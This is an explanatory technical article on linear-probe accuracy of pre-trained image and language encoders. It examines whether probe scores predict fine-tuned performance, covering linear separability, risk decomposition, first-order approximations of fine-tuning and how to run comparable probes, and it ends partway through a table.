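# Linear-probe accuracy of pre-trained models and how well it predicts fine-tuned performance

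## What a linear probe is and why it is used to rank models

A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on the outputs of a neural network whose weights stay fixed. Its accuracy on held-out data is a standard score for pre-trained models, especially in computer vision. People use the score to measure how good the network's outputs already are. Because a probe takes little compute to train, they also use its accuracy to predict how well the network would do if they trained all its weights on the task, though this second use is contested.

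### One task, two procedures

The Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, a common test of whether a model can name the breed of a cat or dog from a photograph, has 3,680 labelled photographs of 37 breeds for training and 3,669 for testing. That is not much training data for a large network that starts from random weights. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, trained a wide version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from random weights and reached 82.7% accuracy. The same network reached 93.2% when it started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

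That earlier round of training is called pre-training. ImageNet is the source data, and naming breeds is the target task. After pre-training, people keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns a photograph $x$ into a vector $z = f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the encoder's weights. In a standard ResNet-50, $z$ contains 2,048 numbers. These vectors are called frozen features when $\theta$ stays fixed.

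A linear probe takes the frozen features and computes

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each breed, so $Wz + b$ is a list of 37 scores. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives 37 probabilities that add up to one. Training looks for the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat p_i(y_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

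where $y_i$ is the correct breed for photograph $i$. The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which grows when the probe gives the correct breed a low probability. The other term is the L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small. It matters here because $W$ and $b$ hold 75,813 adjustable numbers, easily enough to memorise much of a training set of 3,680 photographs. Whoever runs the probe picks $\lambda$ by trying several values on data set aside for the purpose.

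*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Two people with the same features and the same $\lambda$ should get the same classifier.

Fine-tuning starts from the same encoder and adds a new output layer of the same form, but it minimises the loss over $\theta$ as well as $W$ and $b$. In an ordinary ResNet-50, that means fitting about 24 million parameters. The loss is no longer convex, and the result depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and other choices. Fine-tuning also changes the vectors $z$, so the final ones differ from those used to compute the probe's score.

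Chen and colleagues tested two wide ResNet-50 encoders on Pets, using both a linear probe and fine-tuning. One encoder had learned from ImageNet's class labels. The other had learned through SimCLR, their contrastive pre-training method, which uses no labels and trains an encoder to give similar vectors for two altered views of the same photograph and different vectors for different photographs. With the probe, the label-trained encoder reached 92.3% accuracy and the SimCLR encoder 89.2%. After fine-tuning, they reached 93.2% and 92.1%. The label-trained encoder scored higher both times, but its lead shrank from 3.1 points to 1.1.

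### Why the score caught on

The most obvious reason is that a linear probe takes little compute. An encoder with fixed weights gives the same vector for the same photograph every time, so one pass over the data is enough. Recent papers such as *CanViT* (2026) and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compute the features, save them to disk, and fit the classifier without running the encoder again. For Pets, the encoder processes each of the 7,349 photographs once.

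Each fine-tuning run by Chen and colleagues took 20,000 steps of 256 images, or about 5.1 million image passes, each with a backward pass to update the weights. They searched over 56 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for every pairing of encoder and dataset. For the probe, they searched over only the strength of the L2 penalty, trying 45 values.

How much compute a linear probe saves depends on whether the features are stored. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) estimates the compute needed for several tests on ImageNet with a mid-sized vision transformer, the type of network behind most current encoders. Fine-tuning took 184 GPU hours and a linear probe 70, more than a third as long. A nearest-neighbour test, which needs the encoder only to compute the features, took 1.3. The probe trained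 for 100 passes over the data, so presumably most of its 70 hours went on running the same images through the encoder repeatedly. Storing the features should bring the probe's time much closer to 1.3 hours.

Small savings in compute per test add up when many models are compared. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021), which introduced the CLIP encoders, compared 66 models on 27 datasets, for a total of 1,782 evaluations. A search of 56 fine-tuning runs for each evaluation would have required nearly 100,000 training runs. Radford and colleagues add that fine-tuning has so many settings that it is hard to compare very different models fairly, however much compute is used.

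They also argue that fine-tuning can hide a failure in pre-training, because it adapts the features to each dataset and can make up for the failure. A linear classifier can do little to compensate. If every encoder gets the same small classifier, differences in the score should come from the encoders. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models for retinal images, applies this idea strictly by using one fixed penalty strength for every encoder. It also warns that a different strength could change comparisons where the margin is small, so even here the differences do not come entirely from the encoders.

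This is a good argument for people who build encoders and want to know what pre-training achieved. It is much weaker for people who intend to fine-tune, because they can ignore any weakness that fine-tuning repairs. Radford and colleagues chose the probe because it exposes weaknesses, but they concede that fine-tuning beats a linear classifier on most image classification datasets.

### How the practice spread

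In the mid-2010s, several groups trained image networks without labels by giving them invented tasks, such as working out the relative position of two patches of a photograph, solving a jigsaw puzzle made from it, or adding colour to a grey copy. Solving these tasks was not the goal, so researchers needed another way to compare the networks. One way was to train a linear classifier on the frozen network, a protocol that Chen and colleagues trace to the 2016 work on adding colour. Another was to measure accuracy after fine-tuning, which the jigsaw paper of the same year did, according to the survey by Marks and colleagues.

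The word "probe" comes from work by Alain and Bengio, who used linear classifiers to study the layers of a single network, not to rank different models. They compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without disturbing anything. They attached one to each of a series of layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The probe's error fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block, which means the classes became easier to separate with a linear rule as depth increased.

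Linear probing was routine by 2020. Chen and colleagues called it "widely used" and treated its accuracy as a proxy for feature quality. Their main result was a linear-probe accuracy of 76.5% on ImageNet, which matched an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the labels. Marks and colleagues list 23 methods published from 2016 to 2024 and the tests each paper reported. Eighteen of the papers reported a linear probe on the source data, and only eight reported one on other datasets.

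Radford and colleagues widened the range of datasets used for linear probes when they evaluated CLIP, whose encoders learn by matching photographs with text from the web. Their comparison included street signs, satellite images and facial expressions as well as pets. Their best model's average lead over the best earlier model grew from 2.6 points on an older suite of 12 datasets to 5 points on all 27.

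Papers that introduce new encoders still report linear-probe accuracy. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) compares its largest encoder, which has 7 billion weights, with rival encoders by probe accuracy on 12 small datasets. It reaches 97.0% on Pets, where SigLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and text, reaches 98.7%. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) highlights a probe accuracy of 89.3% on ImageNet for an encoder that Meta trained on Facebook and Instagram posts.

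Mishra and colleagues also used probe accuracy to make decisions during development. When they rebalanced the training data so that rare concepts appeared more often, probe accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.7%, and they kept the rebalancing. However, when choosing among three ways to mix images and video during training, they did not pick the one with the highest ImageNet probe accuracy (86.0%). They picked one that scored 84.2% but did better at recognising actions in video.

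People also use probes to choose among existing encoders. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares 24 frozen encoders on how well they detect the photographs and masks that people use to fool face-recognition cameras. Older datasets such as Pets leave little room for improvement. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports Pets scores for six well-known encoders that range from 92.9% to 96.5%, a difference of roughly 130 test photographs.

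### Three forecasts, and a use that needs none

A source probe uses labels from the source data, such as ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while a target probe uses labels from the target task, such as the 37 breeds. Because of this distinction, "probe accuracy predicts fine-tuned accuracy" can mean three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The experiments by Chen and colleagues touch on all three.

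The narrowest claim is that a model's probe accuracy on the source data predicts its fine-tuned accuracy on the same data. Chen and colleagues pre-trained versions of a ResNet-50 for between 50 and 3,200 passes over ImageNet, then probed and fine-tuned each one on ImageNet labels. The two accuracies lay almost on a straight line. Every version had the same architecture and training method, which makes prediction easier.

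A stronger claim is that a linear probe on the source dataset predicts fine-tuned accuracy on other tasks. Anyone who uses ImageNet scores to choose an encoder for pet photographs relies on this claim, even though the score and the fine-tuned accuracy come from different data and different training procedures. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) note in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* that performance on the source data does not always correlate with performance on later tasks.

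The results for the two wide encoders from the Pets example support this. On ImageNet, the encoder trained on labels scored 78.3% and SimCLR scored 76.5%, although the first figure comes from the encoder's original output layer, not a separate probe. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both on 12 other datasets, SimCLR was significantly better on five and significantly worse on two.

Someone who already has labelled photographs from the target task can fit a target probe instead of using ImageNet. The probe is then used to predict fine-tuned accuracy on the same task, so only the training procedure changes. For the same two encoders, however, the one with the better target probe was also more accurate after fine-tuning on only six of the 12 datasets, which is no better than chance. The sharpest reversal was on Stanford Cars, a set of 196 car models, where SimCLR was 8.8 points behind on the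 probe but 0.7 points ahead after fine-tuning. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one pair of encoders whose fine-tuned accuracies never differed by more than 1.1 points. A probe may predict much better when the candidates are further apart.

Marks and colleagues conclude in their abstract that source probes are, on average, the best general predictors of performance on other datasets. That average combines fine-tuned accuracy on those datasets with the accuracy of probes and nearest-neighbour tests, which involve no fine-tuning. To predict fine-tuned accuracy alone, they instead recommend fine-tuning on a tenth of the ImageNet labels.

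Pre-trained models are often used without fine-tuning. A photo service might compute one vector for each picture, store it, and run dozens of small classifiers on the stored vectors, because a separate fine-tuned network for each label would be too expensive. If those classifiers are linear, the probe's accuracy on the target task is the accuracy of the finished system, apart from sampling error in the test set, so it does not matter whether fine-tuning would change the ranking of the models.

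This holds only when the frozen encoder feeds a linear classifier. A major use of frozen encoders today is as the visual front end of a language model that answers questions about images, and there probe accuracy again only predicts performance rather than measuring it directly. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests encoders in this role, keeping both the encoder and the language model frozen and training only a small nonlinear network to connect them. Of the three encoders compared, SigLIP was the best at zero-shot classification (classifying images from class names alone, with no training examples) and the worst as a front end, while the paper's own encoder was the reverse. Zero-shot classification is not a linear probe, but the result shows that a ranking from one use of frozen encoders can fail in another.

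## What the probe's accuracy measures and what it leaves out

An encoder's features can contain everything needed to identify a dog's breed and still give a low probe accuracy. A linear probe can only multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and it learns the weights from a limited number of labelled photographs. Its accuracy therefore measures how much information about the label a linear rule can use after learning from that many examples. The features may contain much more, and fine-tuning can use some of this extra information.

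### Four points that no linear rule can sort

Suppose an encoder describes each input with two features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1. The label is their product $ab$, so it is 1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. All four combinations are equally common. A linear rule computes a score $w_1a + w_2b + c$ and predicts 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Here is how the rule $a + b - 1$ does:

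| $a$ | $b$ | Label $ab$ | Score $a+b-1$ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | No |

A linear rule can get at most three of the four points right. The scores of the two points where the features match add up to $2c$, because the weights cancel. The scores of the two points where the features differ also add up to $2c$. A rule that got all four points right would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

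If the probe is also given $ab$ as a third feature, a rule that uses only this feature gets all four points right, although the feature adds no information because it can be computed from $a$ and $b$. If the encoder instead output $a$ and $ab$ in place of $a$ and $b$, the best linear rule's accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%, even though each pair can be computed from the other.

Two classes are linearly separable if some linear rule classifies every point correctly. People also use the term for how close the best linear rule comes to doing so. A trained probe can make more mistakes than the best linear rule, because training minimises the cross-entropy loss rather than the number of mistakes. On the four points, the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, so the probe gives each label a probability of one half and does no better than guessing. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*,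 Lee and Kondor (2026) mixed $a$ and $b$ at random into 64 features and trained probes to tell whether the two were equal. The linear probe reached 50.1% accuracy, while a quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of features, reached 100%.

Real labels can have this structure too. An English verb agrees with its subject when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement depends on the product of two features. Lee and Kondor tested this on three small language models, using 60 scores that simpler probes had computed from the subject and the verb. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random subject-verb pair that agrees above one that doesn't, where guessing gives 0.5. A linear classifier scored 0.733–0.755, and adding a single learned product raised the range to 0.901–0.955. A classifier with every pairwise product scored only 0.819–0.872, even though it could represent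 anything the other two could. It fitted its training pairs almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones.

### Which changes to the features matter

Some changes to the features make no difference to the best linear rule. Suppose someone replaces every vector $z$ with $z' = Az$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The weights $W' = WA^{-1}$ then give

$$W'z' = WA^{-1}Az = Wz,$$

so every photograph keeps the scores it had before. Rotating the features or changing their units therefore leaves the accuracy of the best rule unchanged, and so does adding a constant to each feature, because the bias can absorb it. If $A$ is not invertible, it erases some directions in the feature space, which can make the best rule worse but never better. Nonlinear changes can go either way: replacing $b$ with $ab$ raised the ceiling from three points to four, and undoing the replacement would lower it again.

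Regularisation breaks this invariance. If a feature is divided by 100, its weight must be 100 times larger to have the same effect, which makes the L2 penalty on that weight 10,000 times larger. With the same penalty strength, the probe will rely on that feature less. Only rotations and reflections leave the penalty unchanged. Retuning the penalty strength makes up for scaling all features equally, but not for scaling them unevenly.

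Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the features vary little. In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) found that the variance of an encoder's features along the $j$-th principal direction falls roughly as $j^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 1, the hundredth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first. They proved that for linear regression on $N$ examples, the time gradient descent needs grows as $N^\alpha$, so training is slow when $\alpha$ is large. A very small $\alpha$ weakens their guarantee on the error for new data. The deepest layers of the networks they examined had values of $\alpha$ close to 1. Two encoders can therefore get different probe accuracies in practice, even if an invertible matrix turns one's features into the other's.

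Lee and Kondor give a reason to want a measure that doesn't change when an invertible linear map is applied to the features. They proved that if two networks produce the same output scores for every input, such a map connects the features that feed their output layers. The proof assumes that the networks have equally many features and that none is redundant. A measure that changed under these maps could therefore rate two networks differently even though they behave identically. They also proved that if a family of probes is unaffected by these maps and has a finite number of adjustable weights that enter linearly, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the simplest useful case, followed by quadratic probes. This is a good argument for using linear probes to describe features, but it doesn't link a probe's accuracy to what happens when fine-tuning changes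 the layers below those features.

### Four sources of error

A low probe accuracy can have several causes, and Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, worked out how to separate them. They start with an ideal case and add one limitation at a time:

- $R_{\Phi,\mathcal F}$ is the lowest error that any encoder with the given architecture could reach with a linear probe.
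- $R_{A,\mathcal F}$ is the error when the encoder comes from the actual pre-training method, but both the encoder and the probe learn from unlimited data.
- $R_{A,S}$ is the error when the probe has to learn from a finite labelled set $S$.
- $R_{U,S}$ is the error when the encoder also has to learn from a finite set $U$. This is the error people measure on test data.

The measured error is then a sum of differences:

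$$R_{U,S} = \underbrace{R_{\Phi,\mathcal F}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(R_{A,\mathcal F} - R_{\Phi,\mathcal F})}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{(R_{A,S} - R_{A,\mathcal F})}_{\text{probe generalisation}} + \underbrace{(R_{U,S} - R_{A,S})}_{\text{encoder generalisation}}.$$

In the four-point example, if another encoder with the same architecture could have output $ab$, the encoder that outputs $a$ and $b$ has a usability error of 25 points, which more labels would not reduce.

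Nobody has unlimited data, so Dubois and colleagues estimate each term from ImageNet, without pre-training any new encoders:

| Source of error | What causes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The architecture cannot do the task | Training error of a network with the same architecture that learned from the labels |
| Usability | Pre-training produced features that a linear rule cannot fully use | The probe's training error, minus the approximation error |
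| Probe generalisation | The probe had too few labelled examples | Error on pre-training images held back from the probe, minus the probe's training error |
| Encoder generalisation | The encoder had too few pre-training examples | Error on test images, minus the error on the held-back images |

They applied this to 169 encoders pre-trained without labels, published over seven years. Usability error was the largest source of error at first, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mostly because of contrastive pre-training. Since SimCLR, the largest source has been probe generalisation. Encoder generalisation error stayed small throughout, and approximation error was negligible. These results are for ImageNet, where the probe learns from more than a thousand photographs per class. Probe generalisation presumably matters even more on Pets, where the probe learns from about 100 photographs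 per breed.

Lowering one of the two large terms tends to raise the other. An encoder that gave every photograph its own feature would let a linear probe fit any set of training labels, but the probe would learn nothing about new photographs. An encoder that gave every photograph the same vector would leave no gap between training and test error, because the probe would do equally badly on both. Real encoders fall in between. A wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV reached 76% on ImageNet with all the labels and 37% with three labelled images per class. A vision transformer trained with MSN reached 74% and 63% in the same two settings. The ResNet's features were more usable, but the probe needed many more labelled images to use them.

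A probe's accuracy depends on the encoder, which of its outputs the probe reads, and how many labels the probe is trained on. The number of outputs, or features, matters because with 2,048 of them, a linear rule can separate almost any 2,049 photographs into two groups, even groups assigned at random. Dubois and colleagues trained probes on either 1,536 or 384 features from the same small vision transformer. With all the ImageNet labels, the probe reached 77.3% on the longer vector and 77.0% on the shorter one. With three labels per class, it reached 49.6% on the longer vector and 57.9% on the shorter one.

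The estimates require the probe's training images to be among those used for pre-training, so they can break down the error of a source probe but not of a target probe on Pets. This limits their use for choosing a model. The survey also found that encoders trained to reconstruct their input, such as masked autoencoders, have high usability error but do well after fine-tuning. This makes sense if fine-tuning can make information usable by a linear rule when it wasn't before.

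### What fine-tuning adds to the probe

A first-order approximation shows where this extra information comes from. Let $s(x)$ be the list of scores that the network computes for a photograph $x$ before the softmax. Leaving out the bias,

$$s(x) = W f_\theta(x).$$

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained encoder weights $\theta_0$ and some initial output layer $W_0$, so the scores start at $W_0 f_{\theta_0}(x)$. Changing the output layer from $W_0$ to $W$ adds $(W - W_0) f_{\theta_0}(x)$. Changing the encoder weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ adds approximately $W_0 J(x)(\theta - \theta_0)$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the encoder weights, computed at $\theta_0$. Each entry says how fast one feature of $x$ changes as one weight changes. The sum is

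$$s(x) \approx \underbrace{W f_{\theta_0}(x)}_{\text{output-layer term}} + \underbrace{W_0 J(x)(\theta - \theta_0)}_{\text{encoder term}}.$$

Mu, Liang and Li (2020) wrote the expansion in this form in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*. The expansion leaves out the effect of changing $W$ and $\theta$ together, and any change in $J(x)$ itself.

The output-layer term is exactly a linear probe. The encoder term is also linear, but its inputs are the derivatives $W_0J(x)$, which are fixed for each photograph, like the frozen features. As long as the weights stay near their starting point, fine-tuning therefore amounts to fitting a larger linear model. For a ResNet-50, the inputs to this model are the 2,048 frozen features and the derivatives with respect to more than 23 million encoder weights.

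The four-point example shows how much these extra inputs can matter. Suppose an encoder has one weight $\theta$, which is 0 after pre-training, and outputs the features $a$ and $b + \theta ab$. The frozen features are then $a$ and $b$, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four points right. But the derivative of $b + \theta ab$ with respect to $\theta$ is $ab$, the missing product. If fine-tuning raises $\theta$ to 2, the second feature becomes $b + 2ab$, which has the same sign as the label at all four points.

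Another encoder outputs $a$ and $\theta b$, where $\theta$ is 1 after pre-training. Its frozen features are also $a$ and $b$, but the derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $b$, which the probe already had. Even after fine-tuning, this encoder can get at most three of the four points right (75%), while the first can reach 100%. The two encoders have identical frozen features, so any probe, linear or not, gives them the same accuracy, and no other measurement of those features alone can tell them apart.

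In a deep network, much of what the encoder term adds comes from the earlier layers. By the chain rule, the derivative of a score with respect to a weight between two units is the earlier unit's activation times the score's sensitivity to the later unit. *Head2Toe* (2022) uses this to argue that, for small changes in the weights, a fine-tuned network behaves roughly like a linear combination of features from all its layers. A probe on the last layer can't use features from earlier layers that the last layer discarded.

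The encoder term also depends on the initial output layer. If $W_0$ is zero, the term vanishes, and the approximation leaves only the probe. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, describe this dependence with a kernel, a function that says how much a training step on one example $x'$ changes the scores for another example $x$. With the bias included, the kernel of the approximate model is

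$$K(x,x') = \big(f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top f_{\theta_0}(x') + 1\big) I + W_0 J(x) J(x')^\top W_0^\top.$$

The first term is the probe's own kernel. The second term comes from the encoder and grows with the square of the size of $W_0$.

Tomihari and Sato measured this for the language model RoBERTa on CB, a small language-understanding dataset. The probe's kernel alone gave 79.2% test accuracy. The full kernel gave 79.8% with a randomly initialised output layer, and 86.3% when $W_0$ came from a trained probe. The trained output layer was about 26 times as large as the random one, and the encoder's part of the kernel was about 500 times as large. The encoder term therefore added 0.6 or 7.1 percentage points depending on $W_0$, which has no effect on the probe's score.

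### When the two scores should agree

A model's gain is its fine-tuned accuracy minus its probe accuracy. The model with the lower probe accuracy finishes ahead after fine-tuning if its gain exceeds the other model's by more than the gap between their probe accuracies. This happened with Chen and colleagues' two encoders on Stanford Cars, where SimCLR gained 9.5 points more than the encoder trained on labels.

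The rankings should therefore agree if the gains are small or about the same for every model, or if the models' probe accuracies are far apart. Gains are small when a linear rule on the frozen features already gets nearly everything right, or when fine-tuning barely changes the encoder in ways that affect the scores. Models with the same architecture and pre-training method are most likely to have similar gains, because their derivatives should carry similar information.

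In *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021) point out that, with a squared loss, the course of training in the approximate model depends only on its kernel, the labels and the initial scores. Training is faster when photographs with the same label have similar gradients. If photographs with similar features also have similar gradients, the same tasks are easy for both the probe and fine-tuning. Deshpande and colleagues rely on this when they replace gradients with features in a quick score for choosing models.

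A probe fitted before fine-tuning can differ in accuracy from the fine-tuned network even when the features hardly change during fine-tuning. Each of 2,048 features may move only slightly, but the output layer adds up all the movements, and the total can change the prediction. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) states that a probe on a network's final layer has the same accuracy as the network itself in the regime where the network behaves like its first-order approximation, but this does not carry over to a probe fitted before fine-tuning.

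To measure how much this adds, Mu and colleagues compared a linear probe, the first-order model with both terms, and actual fine-tuning. To save compute, they trained only the output layer and the top convolutional layer or block of each encoder, and used only the derivatives for that layer or block. The encoders had been pre-trained as part of two kinds of image generator (BiGAN and VAE), by solving jigsaw puzzles, or by learning ImageNet's labels. The target tasks were recognising house numbers (SVHN), sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and recognising objects in larger scenes (VOC07 and COCO2014). The scores for VOC07 and COCO2014 are mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

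| Pre-training | Target task | Linear probe | First-order model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGAN | SVHN | 82.04 | 89.96 | 91.15 |
| VAE | SVHN | 81.95 | 90.90 | 93.61 |
| BiGAN | CIFAR-10 | 62.87 | 70.51 | 71.78 |
| VAE | CIFAR-10 | 52.05 | 61.16 | 65.16 |
| Jigsaw | VOC07 | 57.83 | 61.70 | 67.88 |
| ImageNet labels | VOC07 | 83.59 | 84.95 | 84.14 |
| Jigsaw | COCO2014 | 42.10 | 45.62 | 52.66 |
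| ImageNet labels | COCO2014 | 62.98 | 66.45 | 63.43 |

For the BiGAN encoder on CIFAR-10, the first-order model accounts for 7.6 of the 8.9 points that fine-tuning gains over the probe. The useful information in the derivatives comes from pre-training. When Mu and colleagues computed the derivatives from random weights, which gives the model just as many inputs, accuracy stayed at 62.8%.

In the two SVHN rows, the encoder term changes the ranking. The BiGAN and VAE encoders are nearly tied on the probe, but the VAE is 0.9 points ahead in the first-order model and 2.5 points ahead after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 the BiGAN encoder starts almost 11 points ahead, and the VAE again gains more but doesn't catch up. On VOC07 the encoder trained on ImageNet labels also stays ahead, though its lead shrinks from 26 points to 16. The weaker encoder gained more from fine-tuning in every comparison, but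 it overtook the stronger one only on SVHN, where the two started nearly tied.

There is also evidence that linear separability matters for fine-tuning, beyond whether the information is present at all. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that language models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on some of the places and tested whether it gave the right animal for the others. Across 70 relations, the test results correlated with how well a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models, and still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts and for three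 other properties of the relations. A user can predict from this which tasks a given model will learn well, but not which of several models will learn a given task best.

### Where the first-order picture fails

The approximation treats the derivatives $J(x)$ as fixed, but they change as the weights move. *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks* (2023) gives an exact version that replaces the derivatives at the starting point with their average along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The approximation is good when the weights hardly move, because the average is then close to the starting value. If they move far, fine-tuning creates features that were in neither the frozen outputs nor the original derivatives.

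How far the weights can move before this matters is an empirical question. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, object that earlier work, including the papers by Mu and Deshpande and their colleagues, assumed that fine-tuned models stay close enough to their starting point. They proved a bound on the difference between a fine-tuned model and its first-order approximation, then tested the idea by fine-tuning RoBERTa with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values. On a sentiment task, weakening the penalty let the weights move five times as far, and the difference between the two models' outputs doubled. Without any penalty the weights moved further still, but the difference fell somewhat, so distance predicts the difference only roughly. Accuracy was 92% to 93% over a wide range of penalties,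 which suggests that staying near the starting point need not reduce accuracy much. However, they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and training all the weights could move the model further.

The evidence for the first-order approximation is weaker in image networks. According to *LQF* (2020), a plain first-order model does not match real fine-tuning, and training only the output layer is only slightly worse than the first-order model on most datasets. On those datasets, most of fine-tuning's gain over training only the output layer must have come from effects that the approximation leaves out.

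With a jigsaw-trained encoder, Mu and colleagues' first-order model recovers 3.9 of the 10.1 points that fine-tuning gains over the probe on VOC07, and 3.5 of 10.6 on COCO2014. They attribute the shortfall to the distance between the two tasks, since solving jigsaw puzzles has little to do with naming objects. With an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, whose classes overlap with the target's, the first-order model did slightly better than fine-tuning. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately from other differences between the encoders, such as architecture (one was a ResNet-50 and the other a ResNet-18).

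*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) supports the same idea with a proof for a three-layer linear network. A first-order expansion can describe this network's fine-tuning but not its pre-training, because the pre-trained network already does well enough on the new task that each example produces only a small correction. An encoder whose pre-training was far from the target task needs larger corrections, so its probe accuracy predicts its fine-tuned performance less well. A probe ranking is therefore least reliable when only some of the candidates learned something close to the target task.

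## Running a probe so that the scores can be compared

Two published probe accuracies may come from different procedures, and the difference can be large enough to rank the encoders in the wrong order. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent A New Approach to Self-Supervised Learning*, reported 74.3% on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 pre-trained with BYOL, a method that uses no labels and trains one network to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs for another view of the same photograph. When Marks and colleagues probed a BYOL ResNet-50 with the settings they used for all their models, it scored 72.7%, while one trained with SwAV scored 74.1%. Comparing BYOL's published score with that SwAV score would put BYOL 0.2 points ahead, although it was 1.4 points behind under the same procedure. Part of the gap between BYOL's two scores may come from the encoders,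 because Marks and colleagues used replicas when they couldn't get the original weights.

The steps below follow BYOL's recipe for probing target tasks and list the main alternatives at each step. Several choices have no single right answer, but a ranking means little unless you probe every encoder the same way.

### Splitting the data

A probe needs labelled images for fitting the classifier, choosing its settings and measuring its accuracy. Pets has only a training set and a test set, so the validation images must come from the training set. Setting aside a fifth of each breed's training images leaves about 2,944 for fitting and 736 for validation. Near-duplicates, such as two shots of the same dog on the same sofa, should go in the same set.

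Choosing settings on the test images would inflate every score a little, and it would inflate scores most for the encoders tested with the most settings. Using different validation images for different encoders also adds noise. At 90% accuracy, a score from 736 photographs has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so an encoder's score could rise or fall by a point just because of which photographs were drawn.

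Every encoder should also receive images of the same size. Even then, a vision transformer with 14-pixel-wide patches divides a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches, while one with 16-pixel-wide patches divides it into 196. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoders with smaller patches separately for this reason.

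### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually probe the last layer of the encoder, but it isn't always obvious where the encoder ends. In BYOL, a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features in its final average-pooling layer, and a small network called a projector then turns them into 256 numbers. Pre-training compares these shorter vectors. Grill and colleagues discard the projector afterwards and probe the 2,048 features. This makes sense because pre-training trains the projector to give the same output when a photograph is cropped or its colours are changed. The projector can therefore drop information about colour, which might be what distinguishes two breeds of cat.

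Another option is to probe several layers and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the validation images. This can help with masked pre-training, which trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. According to Lowe and colleagues, features in encoders that predict missing pixels can become more abstract up to some middle layer and then less abstract. A probe on the last layer would then understate what the encoder has learned.

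The last layer has an advantage for predicting fine-tuned accuracy because fine-tuning normally attaches the new output layer there. A score from the best middle layer measures a network cut off at that layer, rather than the full network that will be fine-tuned. A comparison that searches over layers should do so for every encoder, since the search gives an encoder extra chances to score well. Choosing a layer is even harder for language models.

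### Reducing the output to one vector

A ResNet's average-pooling layer produces one vector per image. A vision transformer produces one vector per patch. Most vision transformers also have an extra vector, usually called the CLS token, that collects information from the patches as they pass through the layers. The probe can use either the CLS token or the average of the patch vectors.

The summary token is the natural choice when pre-training trains it to describe the whole image, as DINO does. In masked pre-training, the targets are usually the missing patches, so the objective doesn't require the summary token to be useful by itself. The average of the patch tokens is safer for these models, and it is also available for encoders such as I-JEPA that have no summary token. However, small objects have little effect on the average, since a bird that covers 10 of 196 patches contributes only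 about 5% of it.

Lowe and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They trained the same small vision transformer several times, for 300 passes over ImageNet each, and changed only how they hid parts of the images. They then fitted a linear probe to each vector separately. The table gives four of the results, as ImageNet accuracy in percent:

| What pre-training hid | Patch average | Summary token |
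|---|---|---|
| Patches chosen at random | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Patches chosen with structured "green" noise | 35.9 | 18.4 |
| Blocks, using the method from the encoder CAPI (about 30% visible) | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Four rectangular blocks, using their own method | 67.8 | 68.9 |

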